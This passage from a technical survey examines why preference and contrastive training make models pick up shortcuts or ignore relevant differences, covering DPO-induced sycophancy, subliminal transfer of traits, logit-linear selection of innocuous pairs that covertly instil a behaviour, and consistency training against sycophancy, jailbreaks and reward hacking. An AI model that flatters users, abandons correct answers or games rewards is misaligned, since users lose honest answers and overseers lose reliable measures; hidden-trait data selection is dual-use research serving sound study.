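All six alternatives also train the model away from rejected answers, and all produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. The figures for IPO and APO-Down are less reliable because many replies were unreadable. Imitating the chosen answers increased sycophancy a little under half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers strengthens the effect but is not its only source.

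Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a particular wrong answer. OLMo 3 gave in to these 97.5 per cent of the time before DPO and 96.7 per cent afterwards. The test therefore shows only that DPO made the model more likely to drop an answer when a user merely objects. The model already adopted wrong answers suggested by the user so often that DPO could hardly have increased the rate.

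### Which difference passes to the student

Blank and colleagues trained 15 more student models on pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. A student's rate of sycophantic agreement rose with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the chosen and the rejected model. This log-ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variance between students.

The ratio fits the result better than the chosen model's own rate does. Qwen3 32B gave in only 13.6 per cent of the time, yet the student trained to prefer its responses to those of Qwen3 0.6B gave in 38.1 per cent of the time. As with the bold headings, training amplified the difference between the two models until the student's rate was well above both of theirs.

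The formula's resemblance to the density ratio makes it look better justified than it is. The density ratio concerns answers to the prompts in the training data, but the sycophancy rates come from a situation that almost never occurs there. The rates can therefore predict the student's behaviour only if they correlate with some other difference in how the two models write.

Model size may also explain the students' rates, since larger models in these families often give in more. In the same published results, the log-ratio of the generators' parameter counts fits those rates about as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 against 0.77 for sycophancy when the calculation includes the original OLMo 3 pair. Pairs in which the larger model is less sycophantic help distinguish the two explanations.

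| Chosen model | Rejected model | Chosen model's rate (%) | Rejected model's rate (%) | Student's rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |

The Qwen3 results follow model size, since preferring the larger model doubled the student's starting rate of 12.5 per cent even though that model was slightly less sycophantic. The OLMo 2 results follow sycophancy, but the effect is small. There are too few cases to rule out that the student learns something broader from larger models, such as a readiness to do what the latest message asks, which would also make it give in to objections.

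### The search for the responsible examples

Blank and colleagues first looked for examples that directly teach the model to give in to the user. If a few such examples were to blame, a developer could delete them. Only 4 per cent of the dataset consists of multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 examples. None of these shows the model giving up a correct answer under pressure.

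They then had a judge model rate how strongly each answer in the dataset endorsed the user's view. Chosen and rejected answers scored almost the same on average. But when only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen answer just 10.6 per cent of the time. When the belief was true, the figure was 87.3 per cent. Taken at face value, the data reward a model for correcting users' false beliefs.

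Next, they tried a method that uses the model's hidden states. It computes the average change in hidden states between the SFT and DPO models on the sycophancy test, and compares this with the corresponding difference between the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair. The pairs whose difference points most nearly in the same direction are suspected of causing the sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs identified this way had eliminated 63 per cent of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, removing as many as 60,000 had little effect.

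The last attempt used logit-linear selection, a method from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It starts with a system prompt $s$, an instruction placed before the conversation, that describes the behaviour of interest. A teacher model then scores each preference pair by how much the instruction raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one:

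$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x,s)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x,s)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}$$

Training on the highest-scoring pairs can produce the behaviour even if none of them displays it. In one demonstration, the instruction was to reply in Spanish and the dataset contained no Spanish, but a student trained on the selected pairs replied in Spanish.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this with the approximation $\log \pi(y \mid x,s) \approx \psi(x,y)\cdot\phi(s)$, where the vector $\psi(x,y)$ represents the prompt and answer and the vector $\phi(s)$ represents the instruction. Under this approximation, most examples correlate slightly with any given behaviour, either positively or negatively. Suppose 25,000 selected pairs each push the model by one unit, of which 0.01 lies along the behaviour's direction and the rest points in random directions. The small components add up to 250,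 while the random parts largely cancel and add up to a length of only about 158, so the behaviour is the largest effect of the whole set even though it was invisible in each pair.

Blank and colleagues used this method to pick the 25,000 most sycophantic pairs from OLMo 3's fixed-generator data. Students trained on these pairs were less than 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on random pairs, and OLMo 3's own training settings produced no difference. Removing the selected pairs did not reduce sycophancy either. The method did work on Tulu 2.5, an older collection of preference data from varied sources.

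They conclude that the signal is spread over the whole dataset. The effect of sample size supports this, since random samples of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 fixed-generator pairs gave rates of 14, 27 and 33 per cent. If nearly every pair contributes a little, no small subset is much worse than the rest. But failed searches for such a subset are weaker evidence than the label swap, because a better method might still find one. The selection method, for example, scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer.

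There is strong evidence that the way developers build pairs can change a model's behaviour, even when a reviewer would not reject any of the examples. The label swap isolates the cause, and the effect appears again with a different student in the Tülu 3 experiment. The evidence is weaker for the more specific claim that the generators' sycophancy itself passes to the student, because size also predicts the results well. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the evidence comes from one kind of test.

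The effect resembles subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number sequences from a teacher model with a favourite animal picks up the same preference. Anthropic reports that such preferences did not reliably pass between models built on different base models. But OLMo students changed when trained on preference pairs from Qwen and Llama generators, so the cue in these pairs is probably an ordinary difference in writing rather than a signal specific to one model.

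Developers can choose generators with similar rates of the unwanted behaviour, or let a judge pick answers from a large pool. The first option requires knowing which behaviour to measure. The second reduced the problem in OLMo 3 but did not remove it, perhaps because a judge also tends to favour answers from larger models. Tie training does not require anyone to identify the cue, but it has not been tested on such data.

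Another approach is to audit the whole dataset. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for an instruction that makes an untrained model best fit the preference data. They first optimise a set of vectors in place of the instruction, then ask the model to put those vectors into words. On pairs that logit-linear selection had picked for sycophancy or malice, the method produced a recognisable description of the trait at least once in three attempts for almost all of the five student models. On random pairs, it nearly always produced generic instructions. Hu and colleagues tested only hidden traits that had been built into the data deliberately. They say the next step is to test cases like OLMo 3's, where the effect arose by accident.

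## Differences that models wrongly learn to ignore

A model has a spurious invariance when it ignores a difference that matters for its use. This is the opposite of relying on a shortcut, where the model reacts to a difference that should not affect its output.

| | Output changes | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The difference matters | Correct | Spurious invariance |
| The difference does not matter | Reliance on an irrelevant cue | Correct |

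An image search that returns red cars when the user wants yellow ones has a spurious invariance to colour. One that misses a cow because the cow is on a beach relies on a shortcut. A model can have both faults, and a shortcut can cause a spurious invariance. If an encoder can match images by background, for example, training does less to make it respond to the animal. But the two faults need opposite remedies, because the model has to ignore the feature it uses as a shortcut and respond to the one it wrongly ignores. Training on ties teaches a model to ignore a difference, which does harm if the difference matters.

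Contrastive training can produce a spurious invariance in two ways. If the members of positive pairs differ in some feature, the encoder learns to discard it. If the encoder can tell positives from negatives without using a feature, it may not learn to represent that feature. Ordinary preference training has no close counterpart to positive pairs, but its negatives also leave some features unnecessary for the training task.

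### How positive pairs remove information

Suppose an encoder devotes 80 per cent of each vector's squared length to shape and 20 per cent to colour, and augmentation recolours both copies of an image at random. The copies agree on shape, but their colours are unrelated, so their similarity averages 0.8. If the encoder drops colour, the similarity rises to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, this widens the average margin over an unrelated image from 8 to 10, which multiplies the odds of picking the matching copy over that image by about seven. Training therefore removes colour, even though colour would help tell most photographs apart.

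Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured such a loss using rotation in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. They trained MoCo on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without random rotation as an augmentation. A linear classifier then used the encoder's vectors to predict which of four angles an image had been rotated by, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Training | Rotation angle (%) | Object class (%) |
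|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo with random rotation | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| LooC with random rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |
| Supervised | 72.3 | 83.7 |

Rotating images during training made the encoder much worse at recognising angles and slightly worse at recognising objects. It still recognised angles better than chance, so the layers before the projector retained some information about them.

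LooC (leave-one-out contrastive learning) addresses this problem by adding several projectors to one encoder. One projector learns to ignore every augmentation, as in standard contrastive learning. Each of the others learns to distinguish the settings of one augmentation. It treats two copies of an image as a positive pair only if they share that augmentation's setting, such as the same rotation angle, and treats copies with other settings as negatives. The shared encoder therefore has to keep the information that each projector needs.

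Colour matters more for telling species apart than for recognising everyday objects. In a version of LooC that passes the projectors' features to the classifier, using only the fully invariant features gave 38.5 per cent accuracy on a collection of images of 1,010 species. Adding the colour-sensitive features raised this to 42.9 per cent, while on the 100 ImageNet classes it raised accuracy only from 78.5 to 79.7 per cent. The added features also gave the classifier more inputs, so colour may not account for the whole gain.

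### The content-style theorem

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove when an encoder keeps exactly what augmentation leaves alone. They suppose that a set of hidden variables generates each image. The variables that augmentation never changes are the content, $c$, and those that it may change are the style, $s$. If $x$ is an image, $\tilde{x}$ its augmented copy and $g$ the encoder, training minimises

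$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the encoder's output. The two terms correspond to alignment and uniformity, so InfoNCE with unlimited negatives has roughly this form.

The proof constructs an encoder that depends only on the content and spreads its outputs evenly. Its alignment loss is zero, because augmentation never changes the content, and its entropy is the highest possible. Any other encoder with the lowest loss must also have zero alignment loss and maximum entropy. If such an encoder responded to style anywhere, augmentation would sometimes change its output and raise the alignment loss above zero, so it must depend on content alone. It must also preserve all the content, though perhaps in a scrambled form, because an encoder that merged different contents could not spread its outputs evenly.

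The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The hidden variables are continuous, and every combination of their values can occur.
- The function from variables to images is smooth and reversible, so no two settings give the same image.
- Augmentation has some chance of changing every style variable, and can change it by small amounts in any direction.
- The encoder's output has exactly as many dimensions as the content.
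- Training reaches the global minimum with unlimited data.

The assumption about dimensions explains why the theorem does not contradict Robinson and colleagues' proof that an optimal encoder can suppress a feature. In their setting, the output can be too small to hold all the features that survive augmentation, so the encoder can keep some and drop the rest. When the output has more dimensions than the content needs, von Kügelgen and colleagues found in simulations that the encoder uses the extra ones to encode style because this raises the entropy. Real encoders have thousands of dimensions, which may be one reason MoCo kept some information about rotation.

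They also trained encoders on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the object class from the vectors, and the $R^2$ of regressions that predict three other properties.

| Augmentation | Object class | Object hue | Background hue | Object position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
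| Both | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

Colour distortion removed nearly all information about hue, as the theorem predicts. But small crops left the encoder at chance on the object class, even though cropping does not change the class. The encoder could use background colour as a shortcut for matching crops, and it learned nothing else that the table measures. The theorem rules out this shortcut only under assumptions that these images violate. Crops also shift the object within the frame, yet its position remained fairly predictable when both augmentations were used. Augmentations therefore give only imprecise control over what an encoder ignores, and von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular caution with medical images.

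### Augmentations that destroy the label

This theory suggests never altering a feature that a later task needs. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) object in *Feature Dropout* that common practice already breaks this rule, since engineers routinely shift hues although many tasks depend on colour. If engineers wanted complete invariance to hue, they could convert every image to greyscale, but they rarely do.

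Tamkin and colleagues suggest that augmentation also keeps any one feature from becoming a shortcut. They tested this with a viewmaker, a second network that learns to alter images to make the contrastive task as hard as possible, within a limit on the total change. They used CIFAR-10 images with shapes, digits or letters drawn over them. The viewmaker often hid the added symbols, for instance by adding pixels that made a digit unreadable. The table compares linear-probe accuracy, in per cent, for the viewmaker and SimCLR's standard augmentations.

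| Added symbols | Object, standard | Object, viewmaker | Symbol, standard | Symbol, viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 84.5 | – | – |
| Shapes | 76.0 | 79.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digits | 58.8 | 69.3 | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| Letters | 74.8 | 71.9 | 94.1 | 96.9 |

The encoder trained with the viewmaker recognised digits better than the one trained with standard augmentations, although the viewmaker had often destroyed the digits. It also recognised the objects better, except in the images with letters. On plain images, the encoder trained with standard augmentations did slightly better.

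These results limit the rule but are compatible with the theory. The viewmaker hid the symbols only some of the time. Representing a digit still helps the encoder match the two copies when the digit is readable in both, but otherwise the encoder has to use other features. Tamkin and colleagues analyse a linear model in which a feature's values in the two copies have a correlation $\alpha$. In this model, adding noise to the easiest feature can speed up the learning of the others. If the values are normally distributed, they share $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\alpha^2)$ nats of information, which is 0.83 nats at $\alpha = 0.9$, 0.14 at 0.5 and none at 0. Moderate noise therefore makes a feature less dominant, while complete randomisation makes it useless for matching the copies.

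### Word order in CLIP

CLIP's positive pairs are ordinary images and captions with little deliberate alteration, but it still ignores much of the information in the captions. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this with ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases about attributes, relations and word order. In the relation test, a model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute test swaps adjectives between two objects. In the order tests, the model has to pick the correct caption over four scrambled versions of it.

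CLIP makes only weak use of word order. It chose the right caption in 59 per cent of relation cases and 62 per cent of attribute cases, where guessing would give 50 per cent. On the order test built from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, it scored 46 per cent, where guessing would give 20 per cent.

Ordinary retrieval requires little use of word order. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in every COCO caption, CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 34 per cent of the images, down from 50 per cent. BLIP, another image-text model, fell from 81 to 69 per cent. The researchers call such losses marginal, which describes BLIP's result better than CLIP's, but both models could evidently do most of the task without word order. Contrastive training also requires little use of word order, because captions that differ only in word order rarely appear in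 the same batch.

Their remedy, NegCLIP, adds the missing comparisons to training. For each caption, they generated a false one by swapping nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts, and added it to the batch as an extra negative. They also added images that closely resembled those already in the batch. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with and without these additions. The table gives scores in per cent.

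| Test | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Word order, COCO | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| Finding the image for a COCO caption | 30 | 42 | 41 |

The middle column is the best evidence that the contrastive loss itself leads models to ignore word order. Ordinary contrastive training made CLIP better at retrieval but less sensitive to word order. NegCLIP improved both, so the two goals do not conflict.

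The large gains overstate what NegCLIP learned about images. Its training negatives resemble the test's wrong captions, and the relation score weights every relation equally, even though "to the left of" and "to the right of" make up almost two-thirds of the cases. NegCLIP got exactly half of those right. It improved from 47 to 99 per cent on "wearing" but fell from 56 to 29 per cent on "behind". A caption that says a shirt is wearing a man is implausible whatever the image shows, whereas either of two objects can be behind the other. NegCLIP may therefore have learned partly to reject implausible captions without using the image. Its gain on swapped captions was smaller, from 62 to 75 per cent, on SugarCrepe, a later benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent and sensible.

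Models can also learn to ignore negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which CLIP-type models, including some of the larger ones, gave almost the same vector to "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". It attributes this to both the word-list strategy and the data, since web captions seldom mention what a picture lacks. Adding the missing examples is not always safe, because the paper also reports that fine-tuning on synthetic negations made some models associate captions with unrelated images.

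### Different images with similar vectors

The image encoder misses some differences too. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They looked for pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. A pair might show the same dog facing left in one image and right in the other.

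They built the MMVP test from these pairs, with 300 simple questions about 150 pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 25 per cent. People answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly. Of the chatbots tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison between encoders is still informative.

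Tong and colleagues sorted the differences between paired images into nine kinds and asked CLIP-type encoders to match the images with short descriptions. OpenAI's CLIP averaged about 20 per cent. The best model, with roughly twice as many parameters as OpenAI's, reached 39 per cent, while one with nearly 12 times as many reached 33. Scale clearly helped with colour and the state of an object, but not with the other seven kinds, which include orientation, counting and viewpoint. OpenAI's scores are probably too low relative to the rest, because its CLIP model was used to select the pairs.

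Chatbots that used CLIP as their image encoder tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP did, with a correlation above 0.7. Mixing in DINOv2's features improved their answers about visual details but made the chatbots worse at following instructions. The correlation fits the idea that CLIP had discarded the details but doesn't prove it, because two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, which may be enough for a suitable classifier to separate them.

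### Lost information and unused information

A model can ignore a difference because its representation does not contain that difference or because the final score does not use it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) distinguishes these two causes when the difference is which object has which attribute, using artificial scenes with two objects, such as an orange square and a blue triangle.

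A linear probe predicted each object's attribute from either the image vector or the text vector alone. The test scenes contained only combinations of object and attribute that were absent from the probe's training data. CLIP then chose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on three datasets, the first of simple coloured solids and the other two of animals.

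| Dataset | Image probe | Text probe | CLIP's matching | Matching with an added linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96 | 100 | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 99 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 95 | 100 | 50 | 94 |

Both encoders had kept the information, but their similarity score barely reflected it. For the last column, Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix that transforms the text vectors before the comparison, using swapped captions as extra negatives. On ARO, this method raised the relation score from 63 to 82 per cent, about NegCLIP's level.

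The text probes are weak evidence, because one still reached 85 per cent when Koishigarina and colleagues deliberately trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. An image probe reached 66 per cent in the same test. Image probes on CLIP also got worse in crowded scenes, falling from about 90 to about 60 per cent. But the result with the added layer is hard to explain unless the information was there. Much of CLIP's failure to link attributes to objects therefore comes from not using information it has, as does its reliance on backgrounds.

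*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that the geometry of cosine similarity between unit vectors prevents it from accurately representing attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. These two-object tests weaken that claim, because a fully fine-tuned CLIP chose the right caption every time. The geometric limits may still matter in complicated scenes.

A different limit may come from the data. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that two scenes can have similar captions even when their images are dissimilar. Captions of two small birds on branches had a similarity of 0.97, while the photographs had a similarity of −0.06. Across the COCO training set, the typical mismatch between an image model's similarities and a text model's was 3.3 times the mismatch between two text models. For CLIP's image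 and text encoders, it was still 2.9 times, even though they were trained together.

They also tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Every text model ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45 per cent of the time. A linear map preserves analogies, so no linear map can carry every text vector exactly to its image counterpart. Gideoni and colleagues expect this mismatch to persist in larger models because pictures and words can express different things. Their result is compatible with the success of one added matrix, which only has to rank a right caption above a wrong one. Some blind spots may be easy to repair even if a perfect match between vision and language is impossible.

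### Reward models that neglect the question

There is much less evidence for spurious invariance in preference training than for shortcuts. Most of it comes from tests on finished reward models, which can show that a model ignores a difference that matters but not whether the pairwise loss caused it to.

Augmentation encourages invariance by presenting two inputs as equivalent. A preference pair does this only when it is a deliberate tie, so the preference loss does not otherwise pull the two representations together. The risk comes from the negatives, which share a prompt with the chosen answers. The part of the reward that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels, and scores for different prompts have no common zero point. This is harmless when a developer ranks answers to one prompt, but it matters if the developer keeps every answer in a dataset that scores above a fixed threshold.

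A more serious problem is that the loss may not reward an answer for fitting its question. Suppose the data fit the density-ratio formula, with independent chosen and rejected answers. Detailed answers make up 70 per cent of the chosen and 30 per cent of the rejected, and 98 per cent of both groups are on topic. The weights in the best reward are then

$$\text{detail: } \log\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.3/0.7} = 1.69 \qquad\qquad \text{relevance: } \log\frac{0.98/0.02}{0.98/0.02} = 0$$

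The reward model that best fits these data scores a detailed answer to the wrong question higher than a brief answer to the right one, with a predicted win rate of 84 per cent. If 10 per cent of the rejected answers had been off topic instead of 2 per cent, relevance would have had the same weight as detail. Models that write good answers almost never stray from the topic, so their answers provide little data for learning relevance.

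CLIP's negative captions belong to other images, so its best score measures how well a caption fits the image, regardless of how well the caption is written. A preference loss can have the opposite bias because it compares two answers to the same prompt. It may measure only the qualities an answer has on its own, regardless of how well the answer fits the prompt.

Some preference pairs can't be ranked correctly without the prompt. If "Yes" beats "No" for one question and loses for another, a scorer that isn't given the question gets exactly one of the two comparisons right. But long answers rarely recur in a dataset. When every answer appears with only one prompt, a large enough network could fit all the training labels from the answers alone.

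*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested existing reward models on reasoning problems. Removing the problem statement changed the scores little, but altering the numbers in a solution or disrupting the order of its steps changed them much more. The paper concludes that reward models' scores depend more on whether a solution is internally consistent than on whether it solves the problem.

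A preference model that still prefers the same worked solution after the question is removed may be ignoring the question, but this is a weak test. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers, so the model can often reconstruct the question from it. The model may also treat a missing question differently from a wrong one. Replacing the question with a similar one that has a different answer is a stricter test, because a model that uses the question should then stop preferring the original solution.

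Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, start from the same concern. They split a reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both. Their method estimates the two parts without training an extra model, then uses the prompt-free part to decide which training pairs to prioritise. They report that this improves both the reward model's generalisation and the language models trained with it. The density-ratio formula shows why such a split is natural. For the best reward,

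$$\log\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)} + \left[\log\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_C(y)} - \log\frac{p_R(y \mid x)}{p_R(y)}\right]$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the answer's frequencies over all prompts. The first term ignores the prompt. The bracket measures how much more closely the answer is tied to this prompt among chosen answers than among rejected ones, and it vanishes if the tie is equally close in both groups. A large prompt-free part is not a fault in itself, since clear writing is a virtue in an answer to almost any question.

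DPO is less exposed to this problem than a separate reward model. Its optimum only reweights the probabilities of the reference model's answers, so if the learned reward gives relevance no weight, the trained model's answers stay about as relevant as the reference model's. A reward model has no such default when a developer uses it alone to pick the best of many answers.

### Unwanted sensitivity to wording

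Reward models can also be too sensitive to changes that shouldn't affect how they rank answers. *reWordBench* (2025) takes the inputs of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and changes them in ways that preserve their meaning or at least the correct ranking of the answers. Leading reward models lost much of their accuracy even after minor changes, and some fell well below chance. Razin and colleagues found that DPO's log-ratios also generalise badly to paraphrases.

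These results are consistent with the tests that removed the question. A scorer that relies on surface patterns in the answer can give nearly the same score when the question is removed, yet a different score when the answer is rephrased. A single average of sensitivity can miss both faults, because too much sensitivity to phrasing can offset too little sensitivity to the question.

As a remedy, *reWordBench* trains reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on RewardBench's subset of hard chat questions, and it also helped with changes other than paraphrasing. Alignment with these reward models produced outputs that won up to 59 per cent of comparisons against outputs obtained with a standard reward model.

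A paraphrase pair works like a positive pair in contrastive learning, so it carries the same risk. If the program that writes the paraphrases sometimes drops a "not" or changes a quantity, the reward model learns to ignore those changes.

### Invariance on purpose

Consistency training makes a chatbot behave the same way on related prompts, usually without human labels. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan and colleagues (2025) used it to make models ignore cues such as a user's stated opinion or text designed to get around a refusal. They compared two methods that both start from a clean prompt and the same prompt with the cue added.

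Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which dates from 2024, samples the model's answer to the clean prompt and fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains on hidden states instead. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), ACT records the hidden states for the clean prompt at every layer and uses them as fixed targets, training the model to produce nearby states for the wrapped prompt. In experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, and BCT did better against jailbreaks.

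Africa and Mani asked what happens if the model already misbehaves. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults. Some gamed the measure of success (reward hacking). Others gave harmful advice on many topics after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples (emergent misalignment). A third group relied on a spurious word cue when rating restaurant reviews. The rest were sycophantic and confirmed users' wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors. Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, and measured each fault again.

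| Fault | Runs in which it decreased, all methods (%) | Mean change with BCT (points) | Mean change with ACT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious word cue | 50 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani found that consistency training greatly reduced reward hacking but usually made sycophancy worse, although Irpan and colleagues had used it to reduce sycophancy. Both results can be right because the studies started with different models. Irpan and colleagues used normally aligned models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly good. Africa and Mani used models that were already sycophantic, and they point out that these models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, so training spread the sycophancy to the wrapped prompts. The effect also depended on earlier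 training. With the label-generating methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. The risk therefore applies mostly to developers who use consistency training early or on a model they have not checked.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. To measure this, they compared the answers of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts, and found that the answers diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The explanation fits the results, but four faults are too few to test it properly.

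A control experiment shows that consistency is only part of the cause. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on their own most likely answers, without selection or comparison, reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, while sycophancy stayed about the same (−0.7). Self-refinement, in which the model revises a draft before training on it, raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Training on self-generated text therefore explains some of the drop in reward hacking, but the rise in sycophancy seems to need the revision step.

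In every version, someone has to decide which differences the model should ignore. One of Africa and Mani's prompt pairs asks what to do with a small emergency fund. The wrapped version adds that the user will accept significant risks for higher returns, and training pushes the model to answer as if the user had not mentioned it. A user's tolerance for risk is usually relevant to financial advice, though caution may be the right advice for an emergency fund. As Africa and Mani describe them, BCT and ACT use only pairs of prompts that should get the same answer, so neither loss penalises a model that learns to ignore too much.

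## What harder negative examples do in each setting

A negative example is hard when it closely resembles the positive. Hard negatives are a standard way to reduce shortcut learning in encoders, because a cue that both examples share can't help tell them apart. The equivalent in preference training is a rejected answer that nearly matches the chosen one. Such pairs should leave fewer shortcuts to learn, but several researchers have attributed the fall in chosen answers' likelihood to similar answers, so using these pairs to reduce shortcuts might cause that fall.

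### Hard negatives in encoders

SimCLR draws its negatives at random, so most of them are easy. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, gave more weight to the negatives that the encoder currently places close to the input. The weight of the $k$-th negative is

$$q_k \propto \exp\big(\beta\, s^{-}_k/\tau\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the hardness and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. At $\beta = 0$ the method weights all negatives equally. In the earlier example of two negatives with similarities 0.6 and 0.1, at a temperature of 0.5 and with the weights held fixed, the closer negative receives 73 per cent of the push at $\beta = 0$, 88 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and 95 per cent at $\beta = 2$. The method adds almost no computation because it only reweights negatives already in the batch.

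Harder negatives risk giving more weight to false negatives, items that training treats as non-matches although they belong with the input. The images most similar to a photograph of a spaniel are often other spaniels. Suppose 10 per cent of a batch shows the same kind of object as the input, with a similarity of 0.8, and the rest has a similarity of 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, these false negatives carry 10 per cent of the weight at $\beta = 0$, 23 per cent at $\beta = 1$, 45 per cent at $\beta = 2$ and 86 per cent at $\beta = 4$. To correct for this, Robinson and colleagues estimate the false negatives' contribution and subtract it, using the input's augmented copy as a stand-in for them.

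With 510 negatives per image, their method raised SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy by 7.3 points on STL10, a set of labelled photographs, and by 3 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the gain was small and disappeared as the number of negatives grew. The method matched SimCLR's 400-epoch result on STL10 after 60 epochs. Raising $\beta$ further did not always help. But when they used class labels to supply true positives, which made the correction accurate, the linear-probe accuracy rose with $\beta$ and then levelled off. This suggests that false negatives, rather than hardness itself, probably limited the method.

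Hard negatives can make an encoder learn some features less well. In the later Trifeature experiments, Robinson and colleagues found that hard negatives improved the encoder's representation of shape and texture at the expense of colour. Searching a dataset for hard negatives is also risky with captions. Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke warn that COCO contains many similar photographs, so a caption picked as a hard negative may describe the image correctly.

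Writing the negatives avoids much of this risk. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) trains a text encoder to group opinions by stance instead of wording. Its hard negatives reverse an opinion's stance but keep most of the words, while its hard positives restate the stance in new words. On difficult test cases, accuracy was 78.9 per cent with hard negatives alone, 74.1 with hard positives alone and 79.9 with both.

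### Cues that come with the negatives

Edited negatives can also contain shortcuts. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined tests, such as ARO, in which a model must choose between a correct caption and an altered one. They gave the captions to two models that never saw the images, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, at least one of these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models. The altered captions were often absurd or ungrammatical, so a model could reject them without seeing the image.

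For their own benchmark, they asked ChatGPT to write fluent, plausible wrong captions. They then checked the captions against the images by hand, because a change such as replacing "child" with "girl" may leave a caption true. Finally, they discarded examples until the right caption scored higher on plausibility and grammar no more often than the wrong one did. This filtering holds the two text-only models to about 50 per cent, but the captions could still contain cues that neither model measures.

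Hsieh and colleagues also retested NegCLIP-style training, which adds altered captions as negatives. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of ordinary fine-tuning on the same images. Each row pairs one kind of alteration used in training with its nearest equivalent in the tests.

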